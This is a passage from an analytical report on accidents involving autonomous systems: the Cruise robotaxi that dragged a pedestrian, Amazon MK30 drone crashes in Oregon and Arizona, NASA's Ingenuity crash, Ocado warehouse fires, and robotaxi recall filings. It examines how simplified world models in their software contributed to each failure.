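Cruise (2024) filed a report on the accident with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, which deals with what Cruise told the authorities. The engineering firm Exponent wrote the attached technical analysis, for which it examined the car's data frame by frame. Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data, and the published version has large parts blacked out, so the analysis is more convincing when it criticizes the car than when it excuses it.

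The two cars had pulled away from a traffic light side by side, with the Nissan on the left. The pedestrian crossed in front of them against the signal, passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The taxi's software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

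The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Within a second of that first impact, the taxi's software began to lose track of her and from then on identified her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before contact, when it detected something in the space ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

Quinn Emanuel's report notes that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian. Exponent adds that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, since people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also concludes that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi could have avoided her completely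 by requesting the brakes no later than 0.78 seconds before contact. That deadline came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, which is a long time for a computer to react.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He argues that a pedestrian being hit a few feet away should alone have been a warning, and that the software behaved as if it had forgotten her. He also criticises how the taxi drove before either impact. While she was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that relying on this prediction left less time to deal with surprises, and that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

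The first impact is a plausible case of model simplification, because the model left out the possibility that two other road users might collide and that one of them might end up in the taxi's lane. Cruise staff called the idea that the car should have foreseen this an "insane hypothetical". Software can't reasonably be expected to predict where a person will land, but it needed only to recognise that someone next to the car had been hit and that the car should slow down. The public evidence does not make clear whether the planner would have braked on that information.

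### The world model inside the fallback action

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, then set off again a twentieth of a second later. This second movement was a fallback action, which an automated system takes when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping in place or pulling over.

The software had a separate procedure for choosing its response to a collision. According to Cruise's filing, the procedure considered what the car had hit and whether the impact was to its front, rear, left or right. In this accident, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. A side impact led to a less drastic response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car moves out of traffic to the edge of the road. The procedure also used a map to decide whether the car had reached an acceptable place to stop.

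The fallback action therefore had its own world model, which represented the situation after the crash in a few categories and used them to determine whether it was safe to move. The model was wrong or incomplete in three ways.

1. It had the pedestrian in the wrong place. To find the point of impact, the procedure looked up where the software had last tracked her. By then the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could see only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software concluded that the car had hit her with its side, when it had hit her with its front.
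2. The map was wrong. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to go anywhere. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
3. None of the four impact positions described a person underneath the car. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera until the taxi came to rest, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither identified nor tracked them.

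The dragging meets the test more clearly than the first impact does. If the procedure had registered a frontal impact, it would have triggered an emergency stop. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was even with the first error. The camera could have supplied the pedestrian's position, and Cruise could have stored the right lane edge in advance.

Changing labels, which contributed so much to the Tempe crash, did not affect this decision. Cruise's procedure treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so it chose its response with the same caution whether or not the software had recognised the pedestrian. That default was sensible, but it couldn't compensate for the software's error about her location.

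The Nissan driver was responsible for the first collision, but that doesn't explain the dragging. The taxi had stopped before the dragging began and could have stayed still. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

The dragging ended only because the pedestrian's body interfered with the wheels. One rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software treated the difference as a fault in the car and ordered it to stop. The taxi stopped 3 seconds later. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check compared only wheel speeds, so the errors about the pedestrian's location did not affect it.

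A fallback action aims for a state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term is too strong, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath it. He also argues that the Cruise taxi should have waited for the company's remote staff. They connected within about 5 seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already moving by then.

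A pause of a few seconds after hitting something would have given a person time to intervene, and it would have done little to hold up traffic. Cars do have reason to get out of the way quickly, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco had repeatedly complained about stranded Cruise taxis, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design.

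It is harder to say how far Cruise's company culture contributed to the accident. Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators for Cruise's failure to tell the authorities about the dragging, but that failure came afterwards, so it can't have caused the dragging. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent reviewed Cruise's safety practices before the accident, whereas the NTSB did review the company's earlier practices in the Tempe case. Koopman argues that Cruise took human safety drivers out of its cars too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact as well. An attentive driver probably could have, but the operator in Tempe was looking at her phone.

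## Accident investigations of drones

Public records of drone crashes are less detailed than those of the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco, probably because drone crashes have rarely hurt anyone. When an Amazon test drone crashed in Oregon in February 2025, the NTSB sent nobody to the scene. Its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) is five pages long and consists mostly of standard entries about the aircraft, the pilot and the weather.

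Three accidents have enough published detail to show roughly where the software went wrong. Two Amazon drones fell to the ground in Oregon in 2024, two more hit a crane in Arizona in 2025, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars in 2024. All four Amazon drones were MK30s, a model with six propellers that takes off vertically and then flies like a plane. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an MK30 weighs about 78 pounds and can fly at up to 73 mph and 400 feet above the ground.

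### Oregon: motors that stopped in mid-air

Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to an asphalt pad to land. At 217 feet it cut power to all six propellers and fell to the ground. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. These details come from a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal reprinted as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

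The drones measured their height with lidar. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reports that false lidar readings caused the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. Shutting them down is correct after a landing, but the software was wrong to infer a landing from the altitude reading alone. The drones had almost no time to correct the mistake, because a fall from 217 feet takes about 4 seconds.

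The NTSB's database entry, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from Amazon's recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

Sources disagree about whether rain played a part. Bloomberg wrote that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause doesn't mention rain. The database entry lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but that category is based on visibility and cloud, so it doesn't rule out light rain.

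Both accounts could be based on real NTSB documents. The agency's standard report has an entry for precipitation next to the readings from a nearby weather station. For the February 2025 crash at Pendleton, the station was one nautical mile away and took its reading 20 minutes after the accident, so a brief shower could easily have gone unrecorded. Bloomberg may have seen a description of the weather from a witness or Amazon. The official finding therefore establishes that the software update caused the crash, while rain is at most an unconfirmed trigger.

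Early in 2025, Amazon disclosed that dust at its Phoenix-area site, as well as rain, could mislead the altitude sensors, though dust did so only in very rare cases. It had stopped customer deliveries on 17 January to change the software, but a spokesperson told GeekWire (2025) that the Pendleton crashes were not the primary reason. If both rain and dust could produce a false altitude, the underlying weakness was that one bad reading, whatever its cause, could stop the motors.

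### The missing switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a second way to detect a landing: two metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, that were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30 and hasn't explained why. One source suggested that Amazon no longer needed them because the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 could land in customers' gardens.

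Amazon called Bloomberg's article misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the drone now used several sensor inputs so that a single bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025.

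An earlier crash gives Amazon's objection some support. In June 2019, an experimental air taxi built by Aurora Flight Sciences, with nobody on board, was landing in Manassas, Virginia, when its motors dropped to idle in mid-air. The aircraft had squat switches, but according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, either closed switches or a sudden jolt was enough for the autopilot to register a landing. Strong vibration resembled a jolt, so the autopilot registered that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the landing software didn't use it to detect the ground in that test.

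Switches therefore help only if the software requires them to agree with something else. According to Bloomberg, the MK27's software did. In mid-air, both of its switches would have been open and would have outvoted the lidar, so the same false reading probably wouldn't have stopped its motors.

The Oregon crashes were partly a sensor fault, since the altitude reading was wrong. They also pass the test for a model simplification, because the same shutdown rule would have worked if the software had required more than one sign before treating the drone as landed. The drones that crashed probably already carried other sensors that could have contradicted the lidar, since Amazon described its repair as a software change. Waiting a second or two for confirmation would also have done little harm, because a drone that has landed can safely keep its propellers turning for a moment on an empty pad.

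### Arizona: a crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) give factual accounts that allow a fairly exact timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
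| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone departs |
| 9:49 | It hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58 | It hits the crane |
| About midday | The ground crew's next scan is due |

The crane was about 1.25 miles from Amazon's site, and the planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. According to its log, the first drone was at about 200 feet just before the impact, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong.

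Amazon's crews scanned the area twice a day, which works only if no tall obstacle appears between scans. The morning scan was accurate when the crew made it, but nearly three hours old when the first drone hit the crane. The crane was already on site at 6:58, but the workers hadn't raised it yet. A rule that treated a parked crane as a future obstacle, or another scan at 8:30, might have detected the hazard.

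This is strong evidence of an out-of-date map, but the NTSB's accounts don't describe the map, how scan results reached the drones, or what the drones' own sensors could detect. Other sources provide only part of this information. The FAA mentions a camera and avionics system with backups for critical functions. According to FLYING, Amazon designed the MK30 to use its onboard sensors to find a clear spot when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and to make what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. In the February 2025 test, an MK30 detected another drone that an employee had deliberately flown above it. The MK30 descended to get away and hit a cart that the testers had placed below.

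This evidence doesn't establish that an MK30 could detect a crane boom ahead of it in fast forward flight. At its top speed of about 107 feet per second, the drone would have to detect the boom's thin steel lattice from several hundred feet away to have even a few seconds to turn. The sky was clear and visibility was 10 miles, so the weather wouldn't have hidden the boom, but the first drone kept its heading until the data stopped about 150 feet short of the crane.

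The second drone's log is harder to interpret. In the last four seconds, the drone dropped from about 200 feet to about 60, and its final position was 160 feet beyond the crane, which suggests that it was falling after the collision. But FLYING considers it unclear whether the descent began before the impact. If it did, the drone may have detected something and tried to land.

Amazon resumed deliveries two days after the crashes. The company said it had completed its own review, according to Shepardson's (2025) Reuters report, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Particle.news' summary of press coverage, *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, adds that the review found no fault in the system and that Amazon introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions. A drone can work exactly as designed and still hit a crane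 missing from its map. The review's finding therefore doesn't count against the map explanation, and the decision to add inspections supports it.

The second crash is harder to excuse than the first, because the first drone had been out of contact for more than seven minutes when the second left. Even without knowing about the crane, Amazon could have prevented the second crash with a rule that holds back flights on a route where a drone has just disappeared. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether anyone at Amazon had noticed the loss before the second drone left. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

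### Cables and an apartment building

Later incidents provide little information about causes. On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 in Waco, Texas, delivered a package to a back garden, clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away, and then made a safe contingency landing. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB judged the incident too minor to investigate. In February 2026, another Amazon drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, causing minor damage and a small grass fire. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage*, gives no cause.

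On 20 November 2026, a year after the Waco incident, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in a suburb of Detroit. Like the Waco drone, it was climbing after a delivery (The Machine Record, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, 2026). It lost a propeller, came down on a garage roof and got tangled in power lines. The FAA has opened an investigation (Betz, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, 2026). The similarity of the two accidents suggests that the MK30 has trouble with thin cables during the climb, but no investigator has yet published a finding on whether its cameras, map or choice of path was to blame.

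### Ingenuity: a helicopter that lost track of its own speed

Ingenuity was a small helicopter that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built to test flight on Mars. JPL planned up to five flights in 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years. The last, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop that ended with all four rotor blades broken. JPL and the manufacturer AeroVironment investigated, and JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports their conclusions.

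A helicopter needs an estimate of its speed to land gently. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's chief pilot, explained how Ingenuity estimated its speed in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

1. Motion sensors measured its acceleration and rotation, and the software added these up over time to estimate its position, speed and tilt.
2. A camera pointing down took 30 pictures a second. From each new picture's timestamp, the software predicted where rocks, ripples and other features from earlier pictures should now appear.
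3. The software compared the prediction with the actual picture and used the difference to correct its estimates.
4. The flight controls reacted to the estimates 500 times a second.

The corrections in step 3 matter because small errors in step 1 build up quickly. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so a 1-degree error in the helicopter's estimated tilt makes the software calculate a sideways acceleration of about 0.065 metres per second squared that doesn't exist. After 12 seconds without corrections, its estimate of sideways speed will be wrong by about 0.8 metres per second. The controls then push the helicopter sideways to cancel drift that isn't happening.

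JPL designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat, pebbly ground, where every picture contains plenty of features. By its last flights, the helicopter had reached an area of steep, smooth sand ripples. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the ground the helicopter crossed in December 2023 as the widest stretch of nearly featureless terrain it had flown over.

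On Flight 72, Ingenuity climbed to 40 feet, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. JPL thinks it most likely landed on the slope of a ripple while moving sideways at high speed, and the impact tipped it so abruptly that the spinning blades snapped about a third of the way from their tips. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off.

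The investigators had no wreckage to examine and only limited data. According to SpaceNews, Grip told reporters that steep slopes may have contributed to the accident and that the blades might have broken just before touchdown because of fatigue or unnoticed damage from the previous flight. The navigation problem is better established, because the flight data show the shortage of features and photographs show marks where the helicopter bounced and ploughed through the sand.

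The navigation system had already begun to work poorly on Flight 70. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and Ingenuity landed while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for. It seemed undamaged, so the team ordered the short hop of Flight 72 to find out where it was. Flights 70 and 71 had given the engineers good evidence that their assumption about the ground no longer held, but the helicopter was already in the sand and could leave only by flying over more of it.

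Flight 6, in 2021, had shown a different weakness in the same system. The system lost one picture and gave every later picture the wrong time. The software kept correcting errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter rocked by more than 20 degrees. It landed safely, partly because JPL had programmed it to ignore the camera in the last part of the descent and rely on the motion sensors alone. That works when the speed estimate is good at the moment the software stops using the camera, but on Flight 72 the estimate had probably gone wrong by then.

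### Wrong estimates and wrong maps

In the Oregon and Mars cases, the error arose in state estimation, the step before prediction in the planning cycle, and the software that received the wrong estimate responded sensibly to it.

| Accident | What the software relied on | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | One altitude reading as proof of a landing | State estimation |
| Arizona | A check for obstacles made before the crane went up | The map behind the planned route |
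| Mars | Flat ground with plenty of visible features | State estimation |

Of the three accidents, the one in Arizona comes closest to a planning failure. The drones apparently located themselves correctly and followed a route that led into a crane. Nothing suggests that the planner compared its options badly, and it would presumably have chosen another route if the crane had been on its map. Sending the second drone, however, was a true planning failure if the people or software responsible had information that the first had vanished.

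Closed-loop planning can overcome an out-of-date map, because a drone that sees a crane ahead can change course. It does much less for a bad state estimate. Ingenuity's controls adjusted its flight 500 times a second, but each adjustment relied on the same faulty speed estimate, so neither a better planner nor faster replanning would have helped.

Ingenuity is also the weakest of the three examples of model simplification. A second altitude check was probably available in Oregon, and someone could have reported the crane in Arizona. On Mars the camera was working, but the sand had too few features for estimating speed. A fuller model might have recognised that the speed estimate was unreliable, but the helicopter would still have had to land. JPL's investigators recommended navigation systems that can cope with featureless ground, which may require different sensors as well as better software.

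Both Amazon accidents involved a pair of drones that shared the same software or the same information about obstacles, so the flaw that made the first drone fail also made the second fail. A fleet of identical robots offers little protection against a gap in their shared world model unless the first failure stops the others. Companies that run many copies of one foundation model face the same problem.

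## Warehouse robots: a thin public record and a well-studied modelling gap

A large warehouse can have hundreds of robots crossing one floor, and their planners usually rely on a crude world model. Researchers have studied the weaknesses of that model in detail, mostly in simulation. Public evidence about real accidents is weaker than it is for cars and drones. In the best-known collision, three robots ran into each other and started a fire at a grocery warehouse in London, and the company did not explain in its statements why they collided.

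### Two fires at Ocado

In the automated warehouses of Ocado, a British online supermarket, robots drive on top of a large grid, collect groceries and bring them to staff for packing. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid in Erith, south-east London, and a fire broke out. About 800 staff left the building, and the fire brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, according to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021). The trade publication Fruitnet reported that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid, with no injuries, and the site was working again two days later.

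The statement blames the fire on the collision but doesn't explain why the robots collided. Whatever Ocado used to keep them apart evidently failed at least once. If one robot stalled while the planner assumed it was still moving, the collision would be a case of model simplification, but a failed brake or a programming error would not count. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened without the robots' logs, so Erith can't be counted as a case of simplification or ruled out as one.

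An earlier and much larger fire, at Ocado's warehouse in Andover in February 2019, clearly fails the test, because better predictions of where robots would go could not have prevented the fire or the problems in the response. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) traces the fire to electrical arcing while a robot was charging. The fault set fire to the robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The detection system did not detect the fire, and an engineer noticed it about half an hour later. Staff tried to put it out themselves and turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, so the fire service got its first call an hour after the fire began. The building burned for four days and was a total loss.

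Outsiders know more about Andover because the fire service, a public body, investigated it and chose to publish. The service weighed the public interest against Ocado's commercial interests, and published mainly to support its advice on sprinklers. Its July report gives the number of robots as over 500, while its September report, *PRESENTATION* (2019), gives over 1,000.

Warehouses are private, so passers-by don't film collisions, and the company owns the cameras and logs. Warehouses have no equivalent of recall filings or the NTSB's public crash reports. The lack of published planning failures is therefore not evidence that such failures are rare.

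### Robots as points on a grid

Multi-agent path finding is the task of routing a fleet of robots. The planner receives a map and a start and goal for each robot, and must find paths on which no robots collide. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual world model. The floor is a grid, and time passes in equal steps. At each step, a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two robots collide if they enter the same cell at the same step or swap cells.

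The grid model is simple enough to allow planning for thousands of robots, but it leaves out the time they take to accelerate, brake and turn. The simulated robots that Yan, Zhang and colleagues used have a top speed of 2 metres per second, accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and turn at 45 degrees per second. Such a robot crosses a one-metre cell in half a second at full speed, but needs about 1.4 seconds if it starts from rest and stops again. A quarter turn takes 2 seconds. In the grid model, either crossing takes one step and the turn takes no time.

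The model also leaves out slipping wheels, late radio messages, dropped items and people. In *Should I Replan?*, Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who walks into the robots' area and blocks several of them. The omissions about motion cause small errors all the time, but leaving out the possibility of a dropped box causes no trouble until a box is dropped.

Varambally, Li and Koenig (2022), in *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?*, report that industry widely plans each robot's route separately and uses a reservation table to avoid collisions. Research on planning a whole fleet's routes together therefore can't explain a particular company's accident unless the company discloses its method.

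### How one second causes a collision or a deadlock

Suppose robot A is leaving a narrow aisle that robot B needs to enter. The mouth of the aisle is a single cell, with one free cell to its north and one to its south. Each move takes one second.

| Time (seconds) | A, as planned | B, as planned | A, one second late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aisle | South | Aisle |
| 1 | Mouth | South | Aisle |
| 2 | North | Mouth | Mouth |
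| 3 | North | Aisle | North |

The plan is valid because B enters the mouth just as A leaves it. But if A starts a second late and both robots follow the clock, they enter the mouth together and collide.

This can happen even when A is working normally. A drives out of the aisle and then has to turn north, which takes 2 seconds at the turning speed above. The plan allows no time for the turn, so A is still in the mouth of the aisle when B arrives.

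Many robots can stop when they sense an obstacle, but stopping may only replace a collision with a deadlock. If robot B reaches the mouth of an aisle before robot A has left it, A can't get out and B can't get in. Neither robot's plan includes backing up, so both wait until someone intervenes. Su, Veerapaneni and Li (2024) describe a similar deadlock in *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph*, where two robots block each other after passing a location in the wrong order.

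### Fixing the order instead of the time

The standard repair makes the plan depend less on timing, since it would be hard to give the planner a world model that predicts every delay. *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a software layer between the planner and the robots. This layer uses an action dependency graph, which records which moves must finish before others can start.

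1. The software takes the planner's finished plan and lists every move. It can ignore planned waits, because Dunkel (2024), in *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework*, proves that they add nothing to the required order.
2. It links each robot's moves in sequence, so that a robot finishes one before starting the next.
3. Wherever two robots use the same cell, it adds a link between them. The second robot may start moving into the cell only after the first has finished moving out.
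4. While the robots work, they report each completed move. The software releases a new move once every move it depends on is complete.

In the aisle example, the important link runs from A's move out of the mouth to B's move into it. If A is late, B sets off late by the same amount, whether that is a second or an hour. Even when nothing goes wrong, B arrives at second 3 instead of second 2, because the rule no longer lets it drive into the mouth while A is leaving.

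According to *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), this method keeps a suitable plan safe however long a robot is delayed, provided the delay ends. A plan is unsuitable if it makes robots move in a ring, each into the cell that the next is leaving, because under the rule in step 3 every robot would wait for the one in front and none would move.

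The execution layer also has its own simple world model, which treats a cell as free once the last robot has reported leaving it. If a robot's wheels slip and it reports a move it hasn't completed, the software can send another robot into an occupied cell. The drones in Oregon had a similar weakness, because their software accepted a single altitude reading as proof of landing. Dropped boxes cause delays instead. A robot that detects one can stop, but the others will wait behind it until someone removes the box or the planner finds another route.

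### What the missing details cost

With the execution layer in place, a crude model mostly makes the robots take longer. *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared planners using three different models of the same robots, running their plans in a physics simulation with realistic speeds, turns and acceleration. Planners that allowed for turning cut the average time by 27–33% compared with the basic grid model. Adding speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17–20%. Imperfect plans made with an accurate model did better than optimal plans made with a crude one.

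The gain from modelling speed and acceleration almost vanished on the warehouse map. Yan, Li and colleagues suspect that the robots' paths there shared fewer cells, so the robots got in each other's way less. This fits the principle that a simplification does harm only when it changes which plan ranks best. Modelling the robots' turns also reduced the number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40%. Every run used an action dependency graph, so the experiment can't show how many collisions the graph prevents.

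A learned world model can supply some of the missing detail faster than a physics simulation. In *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict when each robot would complete each move, including time spent waiting for others. For 300 robots in a large warehouse, the network took 0.3 seconds, while the physics simulation took about 27. The researchers used the predictions to choose paths and to change the order in which robots passed shared cells. In a simulation of 200 robots on an open floor, this cut the share of missed deadlines from 69% to 42%.

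Even this network was too slow to run on every candidate plan. A planner that did so removed up to 20% of the avoidable delay with 50 robots, but with 300 it did worse than the ordinary planner on most maps because it had time to compare far fewer plans. The best compromise was to use a faster estimate for most plans and run the network only on selected ones.

Yan, Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on seven small real robots, after retraining the network on recordings of them. The robots' combined travel time fell by 15.3% on an open floor and by 6.8% in a layout with narrow passages. These results are encouraging but uncertain, because each layout had only ten problems and the times varied widely.

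Replanning can help too, but doing it more often isn't always better. In simulations with up to 2,000 robots, Yan, Zhang and colleagues found that frequent replanning with a short horizon worked best for small fleets, while large fleets did better with longer plans and fewer revisions. Each new plan starts from an inexact estimate of where the robots will be when it takes effect, and the timing errors can build up as the system replans. The new plan may also be no better than the old one. Zahrádka and colleagues therefore trained a network on simulated delays to predict when replanning would be worthwhile, and it achieved up to 94.6% of the possible savings.

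An option that needs less computation is to let robots pass through a cell in a different order than planned when this can't cause a deadlock. Su and colleagues reduced unnecessary waiting by 8–20% this way. Their simulated robots stopped at random but otherwise moved as the grid model assumes, so the gain could differ with realistic motion.

### Picking items off shelves

A robot arm that picks items faces a similar choice between following a fixed plan and reacting to what happens, since items shift when the arm touches them. In 2015 Amazon held the first Amazon Picking Challenge, for robots that take products from a shelf. The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, relied more on sensor feedback during each movement than on detailed motion planning, and reported that most other entries had taken a different approach. But its robot also differed from most of the others in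 its hardware and in how closely its parts worked together, so the win doesn't prove that feedback was the reason for its success. Foundation-model agents face the same choice, and closed-loop planning is one of their main safeguards.

Amazon has since deployed picking and stowing robots. In 2025 it introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and its engineers reported that a stowing system had placed items on shelves more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse. That total shows that the system can operate at scale, but not how often a wrong prediction caused a failure.

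### Amazon's DeepFleet models

Amazon has also trained world models on its own fleet. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four foundation models trained on the movement records of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. Such records include the delays and traffic jams that the grid model omits. Amazon hopes to use the models to forecast congestion, choose routes and reschedule work before problems develop.

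The researchers tested the models on a week of data from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of training. Each model predicted the robots' movements for the next 60 seconds. The most accurate model overall processes each robot together with its nearest neighbours. Its predicted paths were off by about 8.7 metres on average, even after the researchers adjusted for timing differences, but its error for the share of time lost to congestion was only 3.4%. A model about nine times as large, which processes the whole floor as an image, did far worse. Its congestion error was 187%, and its predicted robots sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next.

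An error of 8.7 metres is much too large for deciding which of two robots should enter a cell first. The model may still be good enough to warn that an area is about to become crowded, which doesn't require knowing exactly where each robot will be.

The best model also cannot predict a collision like the one at Erith, though it can predict a traffic jam. It predicts each robot's next action, and a separate set of fixed rules then moves the robots. If a robot tries to enter a cell that another has reserved, the rules make it wait.

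## Robotaxi recall filings: what manufacturers said their software had missed

Companies that run driverless taxis in the US must report safety defects to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, whereas warehouse operators can keep faults in their robots' software private. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have all filed recalls since 2023. The filings cover a wider range of situations, such as a towed pickup, a flooded road and a cloud of smoke, than the published crash investigations do. But a filing usually contains only a few sentences on what went wrong, written by the company responsible for the software.

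### What a filing contains

NHTSA's form has entries for the number of vehicles, the defect, its cause, its history, the safety risk and the remedy. In all six cases below, the company left the entry for the cause empty or marked it "not reported", so outsiders have to infer the cause from the description of the defect.

| Case | Date of event | Date of filing | Vehicles | Repair in every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
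| Cruise, articulated bus | 23 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 | 300 | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 16 February 2024 | 444 | 12 January 2024 |
| Waymo, utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 672 | 6 June 2024 |
| Waymo, chains and gates | December 2022 to December 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | 26 December 2024 |
| Waymo, flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits only, 20 April 2026 |
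| Zoox, smoke | 20 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 105 | 15 July 2026 |

No cars go back to a garage for these recalls, and a Waymo spokesperson told Local News Matters (2026) that the company had nothing to ask consumers to fix because it is its own customer. In the first four cases, every affected car had already been repaired when the company filed. Each filing counts the vehicles that ran the faulty software and lists 100% of them as having the defect. The increase from 444 to 3,791 Waymo vehicles therefore reflects a growing fleet rather than worse faults.

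Companies also have some control over the timing, because the five-day filing deadline starts only when they decide that a defect affects safety. Waymo's safety board decided to recall the software involved in collisions with chains and gates four months after every car had received the repaired version, and more than two years after the first collision.

The companies also choose the wording. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which accompanied the form about the bus crash, calls the crash an "anomalous occurrence" and names Cruise's director of communications as the company's representative. An admission that its software mispredicted a bus is more credible than a comment like this, because people who sue the company can use the admission against it.

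### A bus and a towed pickup

Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), describes how one of its driverless cars hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The software detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward with the traffic and that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late.

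This error is almost the reverse of the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded what it had observed about the pedestrian. Cruise's software kept tracking the front of the bus after it was hidden and relied too heavily on its prediction of how the front would move. The two sections of the bus are attached, so if the rear slows down, the front must be slowing down too. Of the six kinds of simplification, the closest is a missing possibility, in this case that the hidden front might brake. The case also partly fits the wrong shape or body kind, because the software misjudged how two connected parts move. It meets the test for a model simplification because the rear section was in plain view and its speed would have been enough to correct the prediction.

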